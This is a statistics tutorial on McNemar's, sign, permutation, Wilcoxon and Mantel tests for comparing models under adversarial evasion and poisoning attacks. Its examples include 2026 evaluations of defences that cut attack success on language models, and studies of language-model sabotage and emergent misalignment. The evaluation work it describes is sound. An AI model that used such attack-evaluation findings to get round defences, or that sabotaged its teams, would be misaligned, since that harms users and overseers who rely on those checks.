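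Many researchers choose the version based on the number of discordant pairs. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), a study of sabotage in teams of language models, used the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the chi-squared test otherwise. This convention applies the conservative exact test where data are scarcest. A split of 17 to 7, just below the cutoff, has an exact p-value of 0.064 but an uncorrected chi-squared p-value of 0.041. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* used the mid-p test below 20 discordant pairs, which makes more sense given the results of Fagerland and colleagues. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, also notes that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. Analysts should choose the version before seeing the results.

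### Why an unpaired test misses the difference

An analyst who ignored the pairing would compare 30.0% with 27.5% as if A and B had faced different digits. The average of the two attack errors is 0.2875, so the standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.2875 × 0.7125 / 1,000), or about 2.0 points. The 2.5-point gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors, giving p ≈ 0.22. With McNemar's test, the standard error is √95 / 1,000, or about 0.97 points, so the same gap is 2.6 standard errors and p ≈ 0.01.

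The larger standard error is wrong for these data because it is calculated as if A and B failed independently. If they did, both would fail on about 0.300 × 0.275 × 1,000 ≈ 83 digits. Both actually fail on 240, and the correlation between their failures is 0.77. With only 83 shared failures, b and c would be about 217 and 192, and McNemar's test would also give p ≈ 0.22. With separate samples and the same error rates under attack, the analyst would need about 4,300 digits per model to reach p ≈ 0.01.

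A confidence interval shows how large the difference might be. The simplest one, the Wald interval, is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, this interval is 2.5 ± 1.9 points, or 0.6 to 4.4. Model A is probably easier to attack, but the difference could be too small to matter. The unpaired interval would be −1.5 to 6.5 points.

McNemar's statistic omits the term (b − c)²/n. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* explains that researchers usually use one variance formula for the test, which assumes no difference, and another for the interval, which doesn't. The test and the interval can therefore disagree near the 0.05 threshold. Tango's interval avoids this for the uncorrected test because it contains every difference that a score test would not reject, and the score test for a difference of zero is McNemar's test.

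Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, reviewed 13 ways to calculate the interval. The simulation studies they cite don't agree on a single best method, but several found that the Wald interval performs poorly in small samples. It fails worst when two models never disagree. If b = c = 0 on 100 inputs, the Wald interval shrinks to the single value 0, which would imply certainty that the models are equal. Bonett and Price corrected this by adding 1 to both b and c and 2 to n in the formula, which gives an interval of ±2.7 points in this example. With 1,000 inputs and 95 disagreements, the correction barely changes the interval, which still runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points.

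### Salzberg's recommendation

Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, was an early advocate of this test in machine learning. Many researchers were then comparing overall accuracies with t-tests, although they had run the algorithms on the same test examples. Salzberg proposed counting the examples that only one algorithm got right, discarding the ties and applying a binomial test. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test a year later, and the tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) repeats that advice, recommending McNemar's test over a test for the difference between two proportions.

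In Salzberg's example, two algorithms disagree on 50 examples and A is right on 35 of them. Salzberg gives the probability of 35 or more successes as 0.0032 (the sum is closer to 0.0033) and doubles it to 0.0064 for a two-sided test. This is strong evidence that the accuracies differ. If A had been right on only 30 of the 50, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.10, too large to reject the null hypothesis.

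Salzberg called the test "relatively weak" and conceded that it does not handle quantitative differences. In an attack experiment, a digit misclassified after a barely visible change counts the same as one that needs the whole budget. If the analyst has recorded the smallest successful change for each digit, a test on those distances would use more of the data. Salzberg also noted that the test cannot compare more than two algorithms at once and requires independent test examples.

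Salzberg also conceded that the test ignores how often the algorithms agree. He argued that if they agree on far more examples than they disagree on, we should become more confident that they are doing the same thing, whatever the pattern of disagreement. A split of 35 to 15 has the same p-value whether the test set has 100 examples or 10,000, but the difference in accuracy is 20 points with 100 examples and 0.2 points with 10,000. The test is still valid, since even 0.2 points is a difference, and the confidence interval accounts for the agreements through n.

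### What makes two outcomes a pair

In ordinary classification, both models are tested on the same image, but in an attack experiment the analyst has to decide whether to pair outcomes by the clean input or by the adversarial example.

Suppose the attacker computes two altered versions of the same clean digit, one against A and one against B. The models classify different altered images, but the outcomes still form a pair because both attacks started from the same digit. McNemar's test then compares how vulnerable the models are to an attacker who tailors the attack to each of them. This is the natural design for white-box attacks.

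Alternatively, the attacker can alter each digit once and give the same altered version to both models. The test then compares how often the models fail on a fixed set of adversarial examples. If the attacker computed these examples on A, they are a white-box attack on A but only a transfer attack on B, so b will usually exceed c even if the two models are equally vulnerable to tailored attacks. Computing the examples on a separate surrogate model removes this bias only if the surrogate resembles A and B equally.

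The two designs can give opposite results. In Zimmer and Karame's experiments, the less regularised classifier withstood more transfer attacks but fewer query-based ones, which the attacker adapts to the target. McNemar's test would have favoured that classifier with fixed examples and the other with tailored attacks. A published p-value is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they formed the pairs.

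Some researchers attack only inputs that a model initially classifies correctly. If they select these inputs separately for A and B, some are attacked on only one model and have no paired result. They can restore the pairing by attacking every input on both models, or only those that both models initially classify correctly.

### Defence evaluations in 2026

Recent studies of defences for language models use McNemar's test to compare attack success with and without a defence. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a layer of rules and checks around five models in three areas of use, giving 15 combinations, or cells. The study ran each cell's 70 attack tasks both with and without the defence. The paper explains that an unpaired test would be inappropriate because both conditions used the same tasks. Here b is the number of attacks that succeeded only without the defence,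 and c is the number that succeeded only with it.

Under the exact test, the defence significantly lowered attack success in 13 of the 15 cells. For the model GLM-5 on finance tasks, the success rate fell from 21.4% to 10.0%, with b = 10 and c = 2, so p = 0.039. An unpaired comparison of the same rates, calculated for this report, gives p ≈ 0.06. Most of the other cells had far more lopsided splits, such as 27 to 0 and 50 to 0.

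We can conclude little about the defence from the two exceptions. Both involved the model Sonnet 4.6, and without the defence, only two attacks succeeded in one cell and one in the other. Since b can't exceed the number of attacks that succeed without the defence, the smallest possible p-values were 0.5 and 1. In an exact test, a defence can reach significance only if at least six attacks succeed without it.

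Li and colleagues also pooled the 15 cells, getting 385 against 11 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. This p-value is too small because the calculation treats 1,050 pairs as independent, although they come from 210 tasks that each of the five models faced. The direction of the result is not in doubt. Li and colleagues state that their tests cover only uncertainty about the fixed tasks, not randomness in the models or in the search that produced the defence. Fixed tasks also don't measure resistance to tailored attacks. In a separate experiment on another benchmark, letting the attacker revise each attempt up to 16 times raised the success rate from 10.7% to 17.9%.

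They used a less sensitive method to check whether the defence interfered with ordinary work. Each cell had 30 harmless tasks. Because the separate confidence intervals with and without the defence overlapped in all 15 cells, the researchers concluded that the loss in each cell was within sampling noise. But comparing the intervals this way ignores the fact that the same tasks were run with and without the defence. Suppose a defence spoiled six of 30 tasks and rescued none, reducing the completion rate from 83% to 63%. The two intervals would overlap widely, yet the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.03.

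In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used exact two-sided tests on 100 prompts per cell to study how a defence's measured benefit depends on what the evaluator lets it read. For one type of defence, changing what it could read changed attack success by 24 to 47 points, with p < 0.0001 in every cell. For another, a difference between 35% and 47% was not significant. Readers cannot check significance from the rates alone, because a difference of 12 prompts could come from a split of 12 to 0, with p = 0.0005, or from one of 22 to 10, with p just above 0.05. Publishing b and c, as Li and colleagues did, lets readers run the test themselves.

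For a third defence, Zhang and colleagues found differences of one to three points, none significant, and said there was no effect. On 100 prompts, no difference below six points can be significant in an exact test. The results suggest that any effect is small, and a repeat of the experiment gave similar results, but only a confidence interval for the paired difference would show how large the effect could be.

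Extremely small p-values can also mislead when several pairs come from the same source. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compared sets of instructions for a system that detects manipulated face images. One set caught 61 attacks that another missed and missed none that the other caught, so the exact p-value was 2/2⁶¹, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹. But each of the 40 people in the test contributed three pairs, so the study treated McNemar's test as supplementary and based its main analysis on resampling people. Counting each person once gives 37 wins, no losses and three ties, for a sign-test p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. The conclusion is the same, but the evidence is weaker than the first p-value suggests.

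### The binomial test in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, also uses a binomial test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) counts the copies assigned to each of the two most common classes and tests the null hypothesis that these classes are equally likely. The classifier abstains unless the test rejects this hypothesis. At the paper's threshold of 0.001, it answers when 100 copies split 67 to 33 but abstains when they split 66 to 34. On ImageNet photographs, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies each and on 1% with 10,000. To certify that no small change to the input can alter the answer, the paper uses a lower confidence bound on the probability of the top class instead of a p-value. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) still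 uses the standard Clopper–Pearson bound for this step, although *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that it is conservative and that a randomized version is tighter. In all these calculations, the trials are random draws of noise around one input to one model, so a small p-value means only that the model's answer for that input is stable. To compare two smoothed classifiers, an analyst would record whether each one succeeds on each test input and apply McNemar's test to those outcomes.

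## Permutation tests for a difference in attack error

The sign test and McNemar's test reduce every comparison to a win or a loss, while a permutation test can also use the size of each difference. It rearranges the observed results in all the ways that the null hypothesis treats as equally likely, then counts how many arrangements give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With ten paired runs, this can detect a difference that the sign test misses, but when the same classifier does better in all ten, the two tests give the same p-value.

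### Flipping the signs

Suppose an analyst attacks a high- and a low-complexity model in ten runs, and subtracts the low-complexity model's attack error from the high-complexity model's in each run. The (invented) differences, in percentage points, are

+9, +7, +8, +6, +10, +5, +7, +4, −1, −2.

The mean is 5.3 points. The high-complexity model did worse in eight runs out of ten, so the sign test gives p = 0.109.

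If regularisation makes no difference, it is a matter of chance which of the two errors in a run belongs to which model. Swapping the labels in the first run would turn +9 into −9, and the null hypothesis treats both results as equally likely. The analyst can swap or keep the labels in each run, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs. The p-value is the share of these patterns with a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one:

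p = (number of patterns with |mean| ≥ |observed mean|) / 2ⁿ.

This example has few enough sign patterns to count by hand. The ten differences add up to 59 if all are positive, and making one negative lowers the sum by twice its size. The observed sum is 53, so a pattern reaches it only if the sizes of its negative differences total 3 or less. Four patterns do: no differences negative, only the 1 negative, only the 2 negative, and both negative. Reversing every sign in these four gives four more that are equally extreme in the other direction, so p = 8/1,024, or 0.008.

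The result is so much lower than 0.109 because the two exceptions are the two smallest differences. No 8–2 split can give a p-value below 0.008. If the exceptions had been large enough to cancel the eight wins, the p-value would have been 1. Demontis and colleagues' white-box result for logistic classifiers on the faces has a sign-test p-value of 0.10, so a permutation test on it could give anything from 0.008 to 1. Calculating the actual value would require the errors from each run, which Demontis and colleagues did not publish. They used permutation tests in the same paper, but only for correlations.

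### Exchangeability

The sign-flip test is exact, meaning its Type I error rate never exceeds the nominal level, if the runs are independent and the two labels within each run are exchangeable. Labels are exchangeable if swapping them doesn't change the joint distribution of the two errors. The observed pattern is then equally likely to be any of the 1,024, so it falls among the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of runs and any distribution of errors. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) gives the general proof, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952.

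With ten runs and no ties among the means, the sign-flip test rejects a true null hypothesis in 50 of 1,024 sign patterns, or 4.9% of the time. The sign test does so only 2.1% of the time, which makes it less powerful. If the differences are normally distributed and the high-complexity model does worse in 80% of runs, the sign test detects this 38% of the time. A paired t-test, which assumes normality, would detect it about 65% of the time, and the sign-flip test comes close to that.

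Exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal distributions. In the earlier contrived example, the two models had the same distribution of errors, but the difference between them was −10 points two thirds of the time and +20 points otherwise. Swapping the labels would change the distribution of that difference, so the errors were not exchangeable. Over ten runs, the sign test would reject equality in about 10% of experiments, and this rate would rise with more runs. The sign-flip test would reject it in only about 2%.

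Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the sign-flip test is valid in large samples for the hypothesis that the mean difference is zero, even if the differences are not symmetric. This is because the variance of the flipped means is the sum of the squared differences divided by n², which approaches the actual variance of the observed mean as the number of runs grows, provided the true mean difference is zero. With few runs and very skewed differences, the test is only approximate.

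### Wilcoxon's version

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test applies the same procedure to ranks, with tied differences sharing the average of their ranks. In the example, the two losses have ranks 1 and 2, so the p-value is 10/1,024, or 0.010, as in the earlier calculation.

This is slightly higher than the 0.008 from flipping signs because one more pattern counts as extreme, the one in which only the 4-point difference is negative. That difference has rank 3, which ties with the observed rank sum of 1 + 2. The pattern is not as extreme when measured in points, because 4 points is more than 1 + 2 points.

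For more than about 25 differences, Demšar uses a normal approximation:

z = (T − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24),

where T is the smaller of the two rank sums. It is already decent for ten runs, with z = −2.50 and p ≈ 0.012. Demšar also advises against rounding the differences first, since the resulting ties reduce the test's power.

Ranks limit the influence of one extreme run. Whether that is desirable depends on the claim, because the three tests can disagree badly:

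| Paired differences | Sign test | Wilcoxon | Sign flips on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: eight wins, two small losses | 0.109 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Nine wins by 1 point, one loss by 20 | 0.021 | 0.092 | 1.000 |
| Darwin's 15 pairs of plants | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Ten wins by any margins | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the 20-point loss is larger than the nine wins combined, so every pattern of signs gives a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The sign test correctly indicates that one model usually does worse, while the sign-flip test correctly gives no evidence that its average error is higher.

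The third row uses Charles Darwin's measurements of maize, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) analyses with sign flips. The cross-fertilised plant was taller than its self-fertilised partner in 13 of the 15 pairs, but the two exceptions were among the six largest differences. Of the 32,768 sign patterns, 863 had a mean at least as high as the observed one, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.026. The two-sided value in the table is twice that. So the sign-flip test does not always give the lower p-value, and an analyst who runs all three tests and reports the smallest p-value will find too many differences. Sign flips on the mean are the natural choice for a claim about average attack error, and the analyst should commit to them before seeing the data.

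### Ten unanimous runs

If the high-complexity model does worse in all ten runs, only the observed pattern and its mirror image are that extreme. The p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002, the same minimum as for the sign test. A permutation test would therefore have given the same p-value as the sign test in the 27 comparisons where Demontis and colleagues probably had ten wins out of ten.

A paired t-test has no such minimum, and with a gap of 77 points it could give a very small p-value. But that p-value depends on the assumption that the differences are normal, and Demšar points out that small samples are too small to check this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, takes a more sensible approach. When there are few distinguishable rearrangements, it relies mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and uses the permutation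 test as supporting evidence.

### Random patterns and the p-value of zero

A computer can go through 1,024 patterns instantly, but 30 runs have more than a billion. The usual solution is to draw B patterns at random and count the number k that are at least as extreme as the observed result. The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the observed pattern, which is itself one of the possible arrangements.

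Many programs leave it out and report k/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is a mistake, even though k/B is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that a full count would give. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 results, so k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to B. The chance that k/B is at or below a level α is therefore

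(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1),

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 100 random patterns and α = 0.05, this is 6/101, or 5.9%. With α = 0.001, it is 1/101, about ten times the nominal rate.

The most visible symptom is a reported p-value of zero. Counting every pattern can never give zero, because the observed pattern is one of them, and counting fewer patterns cannot make the evidence stronger. In an example from Phipson and Smyth, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had an effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

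The (k + 1)/(B + 1) rule is slightly conservative if the same arrangement can be drawn more than once. For two groups of five, 100 random draws and k = 0, the rule gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth's exact calculation gives 0.0080. The difference disappears when the number of possible arrangements is large. Sampling is unnecessary for ten paired runs. About 20 of 10,000 random patterns would match a unanimous result or its mirror image, so the p-value would still be about 0.002, but with added noise.

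*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* follows the rule with B = 10,000, so the smallest p-value it can report is 1/10,001. Researchers should state B alongside the p-value, since "p = 0.0001" may mean only that none of 10,000 patterns was as extreme.

### Swapping outcomes on single inputs

The same test works on individual attacked inputs if the claim is about two particular trained models. For each digit, the analyst swaps the two models' outcomes with probability 1/2. Swapping identical outcomes changes nothing, so only the digits on which the models disagree affect the result. Each of these adds +1 or −1 to the difference in mistakes with equal probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, the permutation test is therefore the same as McNemar's exact test, which gives p = 0.0134 for the earlier split of 60 to 35.

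A permutation test becomes useful when the outcomes are more detailed than success or failure. If an attacker tries each digit ten times from different random starting points, the test can compare the number of successes per digit. It can also compare the sizes of the smallest changes that fool each classifier, which McNemar's test does not use.

An analyst can often avoid random sampling, even though a thousand inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, give an exact method for scores that are whole numbers and add up over inputs. The method starts with a total of zero and goes through the inputs one by one. Each input raises or lowers the total by its difference with equal probability, and the method updates the probability of every possible total. After the last input, it adds up the probabilities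 of all totals at least as extreme as the observed one. A faster version, which combines the inputs in halves, handled 10,000 sentences in about a tenth of a second, ten times as fast as drawing 20,000 random patterns. The paper's random sampling algorithm, included for comparison, returns k/B and so can produce a p-value of zero.

### Unpaired runs

Sometimes the errors are not paired, for example because two laboratories trained the models separately on different data. The null hypothesis is then that all the errors come from one distribution, and the analyst pools them and reassigns the labels in every possible way. Ronald Fisher's tea experiment of 1935, which Ritzwoller and colleagues retell, uses the same logic. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Eight cups, four of each kind, can be labelled in 70 ways, so the probability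 of guessing them all correctly is 1/70.

With ten runs per model, there are 184,756 ways to assign the labels. An unpaired test has more possible arrangements than a paired one, so it can reach lower p-values in small experiments. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, with five runs per model, compared with 0.0625 with five pairs.

This does not justify shuffling paired data as if they were unpaired. Suppose the low-complexity model's errors in the ten runs were 20%, 24%, 28% and so on up to 56%, because some data splits are much harder than others. Adding the ten differences from the example gives high-complexity errors between 29% and 54%. The mean gap is still 5.3 points, but shuffling all 20 errors gives a p-value of about 0.3 instead of 0.008. Shuffling mixes easy runs with hard ones, which brings back the variation between runs that pairing had removed and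 makes the difference harder to detect. If the two errors in a run tended to move in opposite directions, the same mistake would make the p-value too small.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) advises against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group, because they produced too many false positives in its simulations. This advice probably stems from a bug in the simulation code. With two runs per group and a modest true difference, the paper's permutation test rejected equality about 30% of the time. But four results can be split into two pairs in only six ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, and a correct test would never reject at the 5% level. The most likely cause is that the code did not count rearrangements that tie with the observed difference. The real problem with permutation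 tests on few runs is low power.

### Equal means with unequal spread

A more serious objection is that a permutation test can reject too often when two models have the same average error but one varies more between runs. Shuffling assumes the two distributions are identical, so a rejection may be due to the difference in spread rather than a difference in means. This is plausible here because weakly regularised models tend to be more sensitive to their training data.

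The trouble arises in unpaired comparisons with groups of different sizes. With m runs of model A and n runs of model B, the difference in mean errors has a true variance of

σ_A²/m + σ_B²/n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations between runs. In large samples, the shuffled differences have a variance of about

σ_A²/n + σ_B²/m.

The group sizes are swapped between the two expressions because shuffling spreads A's variable results over both groups. The expressions are equal only if the groups are the same size or the models are equally variable.

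Suppose model A is expensive to train and has only ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points, while model B has 40 runs and a standard deviation of 2 points. The true variance of the difference in means is 6.5, but the variance after shuffling is only 2.0. By the large-sample formula, the test would reject a true hypothesis of equal means about 28% of the time instead of 5%. If A had 40 runs and B had ten, the test would almost never reject a true hypothesis, but it would miss many real differences. Ritzwoller and colleagues add that when the test over-rejects, a model with a slightly lower true mean can come out significantly higher.

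The remedy is to studentise the difference, which means dividing it by its estimated standard error:

S = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/m + s_B²/n),

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations in the data. This is the statistic of Welch's t-test. The analyst recalculates all of it, including the standard deviations, for every rearrangement. Both the real and the shuffled values of S then follow roughly a standard normal distribution when the means are equal, whatever the spreads. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, proved that the studentised test remains exact if the two distributions are identical, and is valid in large samples if only the means are equal. It costs almost nothing to compute, so there is little reason to use the plain difference for unpaired runs.

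Equal group sizes protect a comparison of means but not one of medians. Chung and Romano simulated one-sided tests at the 5% level on two normal distributions with the same median and different spreads. With 101 observations per group, the plain permutation test rejected 23% of the time and the studentised one 6%. But with groups of 13 and 21, the rates were 15.2% and 14.6%, so studentising hardly helped. Skewed data can also undermine a comparison of means. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, tests of means had false positive rates of about 7% to 10% when the distributions were skewed and differed in spread, even with equal groups and many runs. Switching to ranks does not reliably fix this, since the Mann–Whitney test's false positive rate exceeded 10% at every sample size for two-peaked distributions with unequal spreads.

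The objection is weaker for single attacked inputs, because each outcome is either right or wrong, so two models with the same attack error also have the same spread. The problem can return if the rate covers only some inputs, such as those that each model classified correctly before the attack. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) simulated a similar case, comparing two groups' false-negative rates, which cover only the truly positive cases. At the 5% level, the plain permutation test rejected a true null hypothesis 12.2% of the time and the studentised test 4.9%.

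The objection mostly doesn't apply to paired runs, the design that Demontis and colleagues used. The sign-flip test uses the differences within runs, which can be symmetric around zero even if one model's errors vary four times as much as the other's. If the errors are normally distributed and the means are equal, the differences are always symmetric around zero and the test is exact. *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) cites earlier recommendations to use the studentised statistic for matched pairs too, but studentising doesn't change the p-value. Flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so both statistics rank the sign patterns in the same order. In the ten-run example, the p-value is 0.008 with either statistic.

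## Permutation tests for correlations between models

Demontis and colleagues compared models with binomial tests and used permutation tests to check whether attacks transfer better between models whose gradients point in similar directions. They found strong correlations for evasion and weaker ones for poisoning, all with p-values below 0.05. These p-values are too small because the tests treat up to 100 pairs of models as independent, when the pairs come from only ten model configurations. The strong correlations would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the weakest might not.

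### Gradient alignment

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's input gradient, so it should work best when the target's gradient points the same way. Demontis and colleagues measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖),

where ∇ℓ̂ is the surrogate's gradient and ∇ℓ the target's. R is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the attacker may move an image by a small straight-line distance, a transfer attack raises the target's loss by about R times as much as a white-box attack would.

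They averaged R over the test inputs for every pair of surrogate and target, then correlated the average with perturbation similarity and with the error ratio. Perturbation similarity is how closely the changes computed on the surrogate match those computed on the target. The error ratio is the target's error under the transfer attack divided by its error under a white-box attack. The evasion experiments had ten surrogates and ten targets, for 100 pairs, and the poisoning experiments had eight of each, for 64. A surrogate and a target with the same settings are still different models because they were trained on different data.

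The table gives each correlation with its p-value in brackets.

| Attack and dataset | Similarity, Pearson | Similarity, Kendall | Error ratio, Pearson | Error ratio, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, digits | 0.99 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.93 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.91 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.72 (<10⁻¹⁰) |
| Evasion, DREBIN | 0.91 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.74 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.69 (<10⁻¹⁰) | 0.48 (<10⁻¹⁰) |
| Poisoning, digits | 0.65 (<10⁻⁸) | 0.35 (<10⁻⁴) | 0.31 (0.01) | 0.21 (0.02) |
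| Poisoning, LFW | 0.45 (<10⁻³) | 0.27 (<10⁻²) | 0.31 (0.01) | 0.19 (0.03) |

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Kendall's coefficient depends only on how the points rank on each quantity. It is the share of pairs of points that rank in the same order on both quantities, minus the share that rank in opposite orders.

The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the attack on an image mostly follows the gradient for a linear classifier, so similar gradients produce similar perturbations almost by construction. The error ratio tests whether alignment predicts transfer, and there the theory fits evasion well but poisoning poorly. Some poisoning attacks did more damage through a surrogate than directly, which alignment can't explain because a cosine can't exceed 1. At 10% poisoning on the digits, points computed on the low-complexity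 ridge surrogate gave the low-complexity linear SVM an error of 10%, compared with 7% for the white-box attack. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate can help the attacker find a better solution.

### Shuffling the pairs

In the ordinary permutation test for a correlation, the analyst lists the alignment and the error ratio of each pair in two columns, shuffles one column many times and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle.

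Demontis and colleagues say that they used a permutation test but do not give the number of shuffles. By the (k + 1)/(B + 1) rule, a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ would take about ten billion random shuffles, so the printed values may come from a formula instead. The usual one for Pearson's coefficient is

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

which the analyst compares with the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For r = 0.65 and n = 64 it gives p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹, which matches the printed "<10⁻⁸", and for r = 0.31 it gives 0.013. In fact, all eight poisoning p-values agree with the textbook formulas for 64 independent pairs, once the rounding of the coefficients is taken into account. This is an inference from the numbers. It makes little difference to the main problem, since the formulas and the shuffles both assume that the pairs are interchangeable.

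### Ten configurations, 100 pairs

Each configuration fills one row of the matrix as a surrogate and one column as a target. If its gradients are erratic, all 19 of those entries tend to be low. On the digits, the high-complexity linear SVM had an alignment of at most 0.35 with any model, while the low-complexity one reached 0.88.

The published matrices show how strong this pattern is. One number for each surrogate plus one for each target accounts for 89% of the variation in alignment on the digits and 47% on DREBIN (calculated here from the rounded entries). For 100 unrelated numbers, the expected share would be 18%. The matrices are also nearly symmetric, so 90 of the 100 pairs are roughly 45 pairs counted twice. The two linear SVMs have an alignment of 0.35 when the high-complexity one is the surrogate and 0.32 when the roles are reversed.

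Shuffling single pairs destroys these patterns, so the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.10, as they would for 100 independent points. If the analyst instead permuted the model labels, keeping every row and column together, the standard deviation on the digits would be about 0.3. It would be larger because most of the variation lies between models, so the correlation depends mainly on how ten model averages are paired.

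If the correlation between two such matrices were 0.5, the ordinary test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁷, but a test that accounts for the wider spread would give roughly 0.1.

### The Mantel test

The standard way to keep rows and columns together is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) describes the procedure. The analyst calculates two matrices of distances between the same objects, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The analyst then repeatedly relabels the objects in one matrix at random, recalculating the sum each time. The p-value comes from the position of the observed sum among the relabelled ones. Using the correlation instead of the sum gives the same p-value, because relabelling doesn't change either matrix's mean or spread.

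The same procedure works for surrogates and targets. Here is an invented example with three models, where rows are surrogates and columns are targets:

| Surrogate | Alignment with A | With B | With C | Error ratio on A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correlation over the nine pairs is 0.99. To exchange A and B in the alignment matrix, the analyst swaps the first two rows and also the first two columns, and leaves the error ratios alone. Three models can be put in six orders:

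| Order of models in the alignment matrix | Correlation with the error ratios |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (observed) | 0.99 |
| B, A, C | 0.90 |
| C, B, A | 0.12 |
| C, A, B | 0.02 |
| B, C, A | −0.16 |
| A, C, B | −0.18 |

The Mantel test gives p = 1/6, or 0.17, because the observed correlation is the highest of the six obtained by reordering the model labels. Shuffling the nine pairs freely would give p = 0.00007, because only 24 of the 362,880 possible orders give a correlation at least as high. The Mantel result is the sensible one because the pairs are not independent. A and B align well with each other and C aligns badly with both, but this pattern amounts to one fact about C. Three models therefore provide little evidence, even though they form nine pairs.

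Ten configurations can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so the smallest attainable p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. With eight configurations, there are 40,320 orders and the smallest p-value is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. A Mantel test on these data therefore could not produce the p-value of "<10⁻¹⁰", or the "<10⁻⁸" for poisoning.

An analyst could reach lower p-values by relabelling surrogates and targets separately, which allows about 13 trillion arrangements for ten configurations. But this would separate surrogates from targets with the same settings. Pairs with the same settings tend to have both high alignment and good transfer, so their similarity would count as evidence of a correlation. Relabelling surrogates and targets together keeps these pairs on the diagonal, which makes the comparison fairer.

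The evasion correlations would probably remain significant. On the digits, only orders that exchange nearly identical models could come close to 0.99, and the 0.91 for the error ratio is also about three times the wider standard deviation. The correlations between alignment and error ratio for poisoning could lose significance far more easily. A Pearson coefficient of 0.31 would no longer be significant at the 5% level if the spread were about 30% wider than for independent pairs, and the Kendall coefficient of 0.19 on the faces would no longer be significant if it were about 13% wider. The dependence in the poisoning matrices may be milder than on the digits under evasion, where the spread tripled, but it would have to be very mild for these correlations to remain significant. This would be easy to check with the original matrices, because a computer can go through all 40,320 orders in seconds.

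### When relabelling models is not enough

The Mantel test assumes that the models themselves are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. This assumption can fail badly in ecology, where researchers often use the test on measurements from different places. Nearby places tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation, so they are not exchangeable with distant ones.

Guillot and Rousset simulated two unrelated variables that each varied smoothly over a map, and measured both at 50 sites. Sites close together have similar values of both variables, so small differences in one tend to coincide with small differences in the other. Relabelling the sites breaks up this smoothness as well as any real association. The relabelled correlations therefore vary too little, and the observed one looks unusual. With strong autocorrelation, tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 25%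 to 40% of the time, and the rate rose to 55% with 200 sites.

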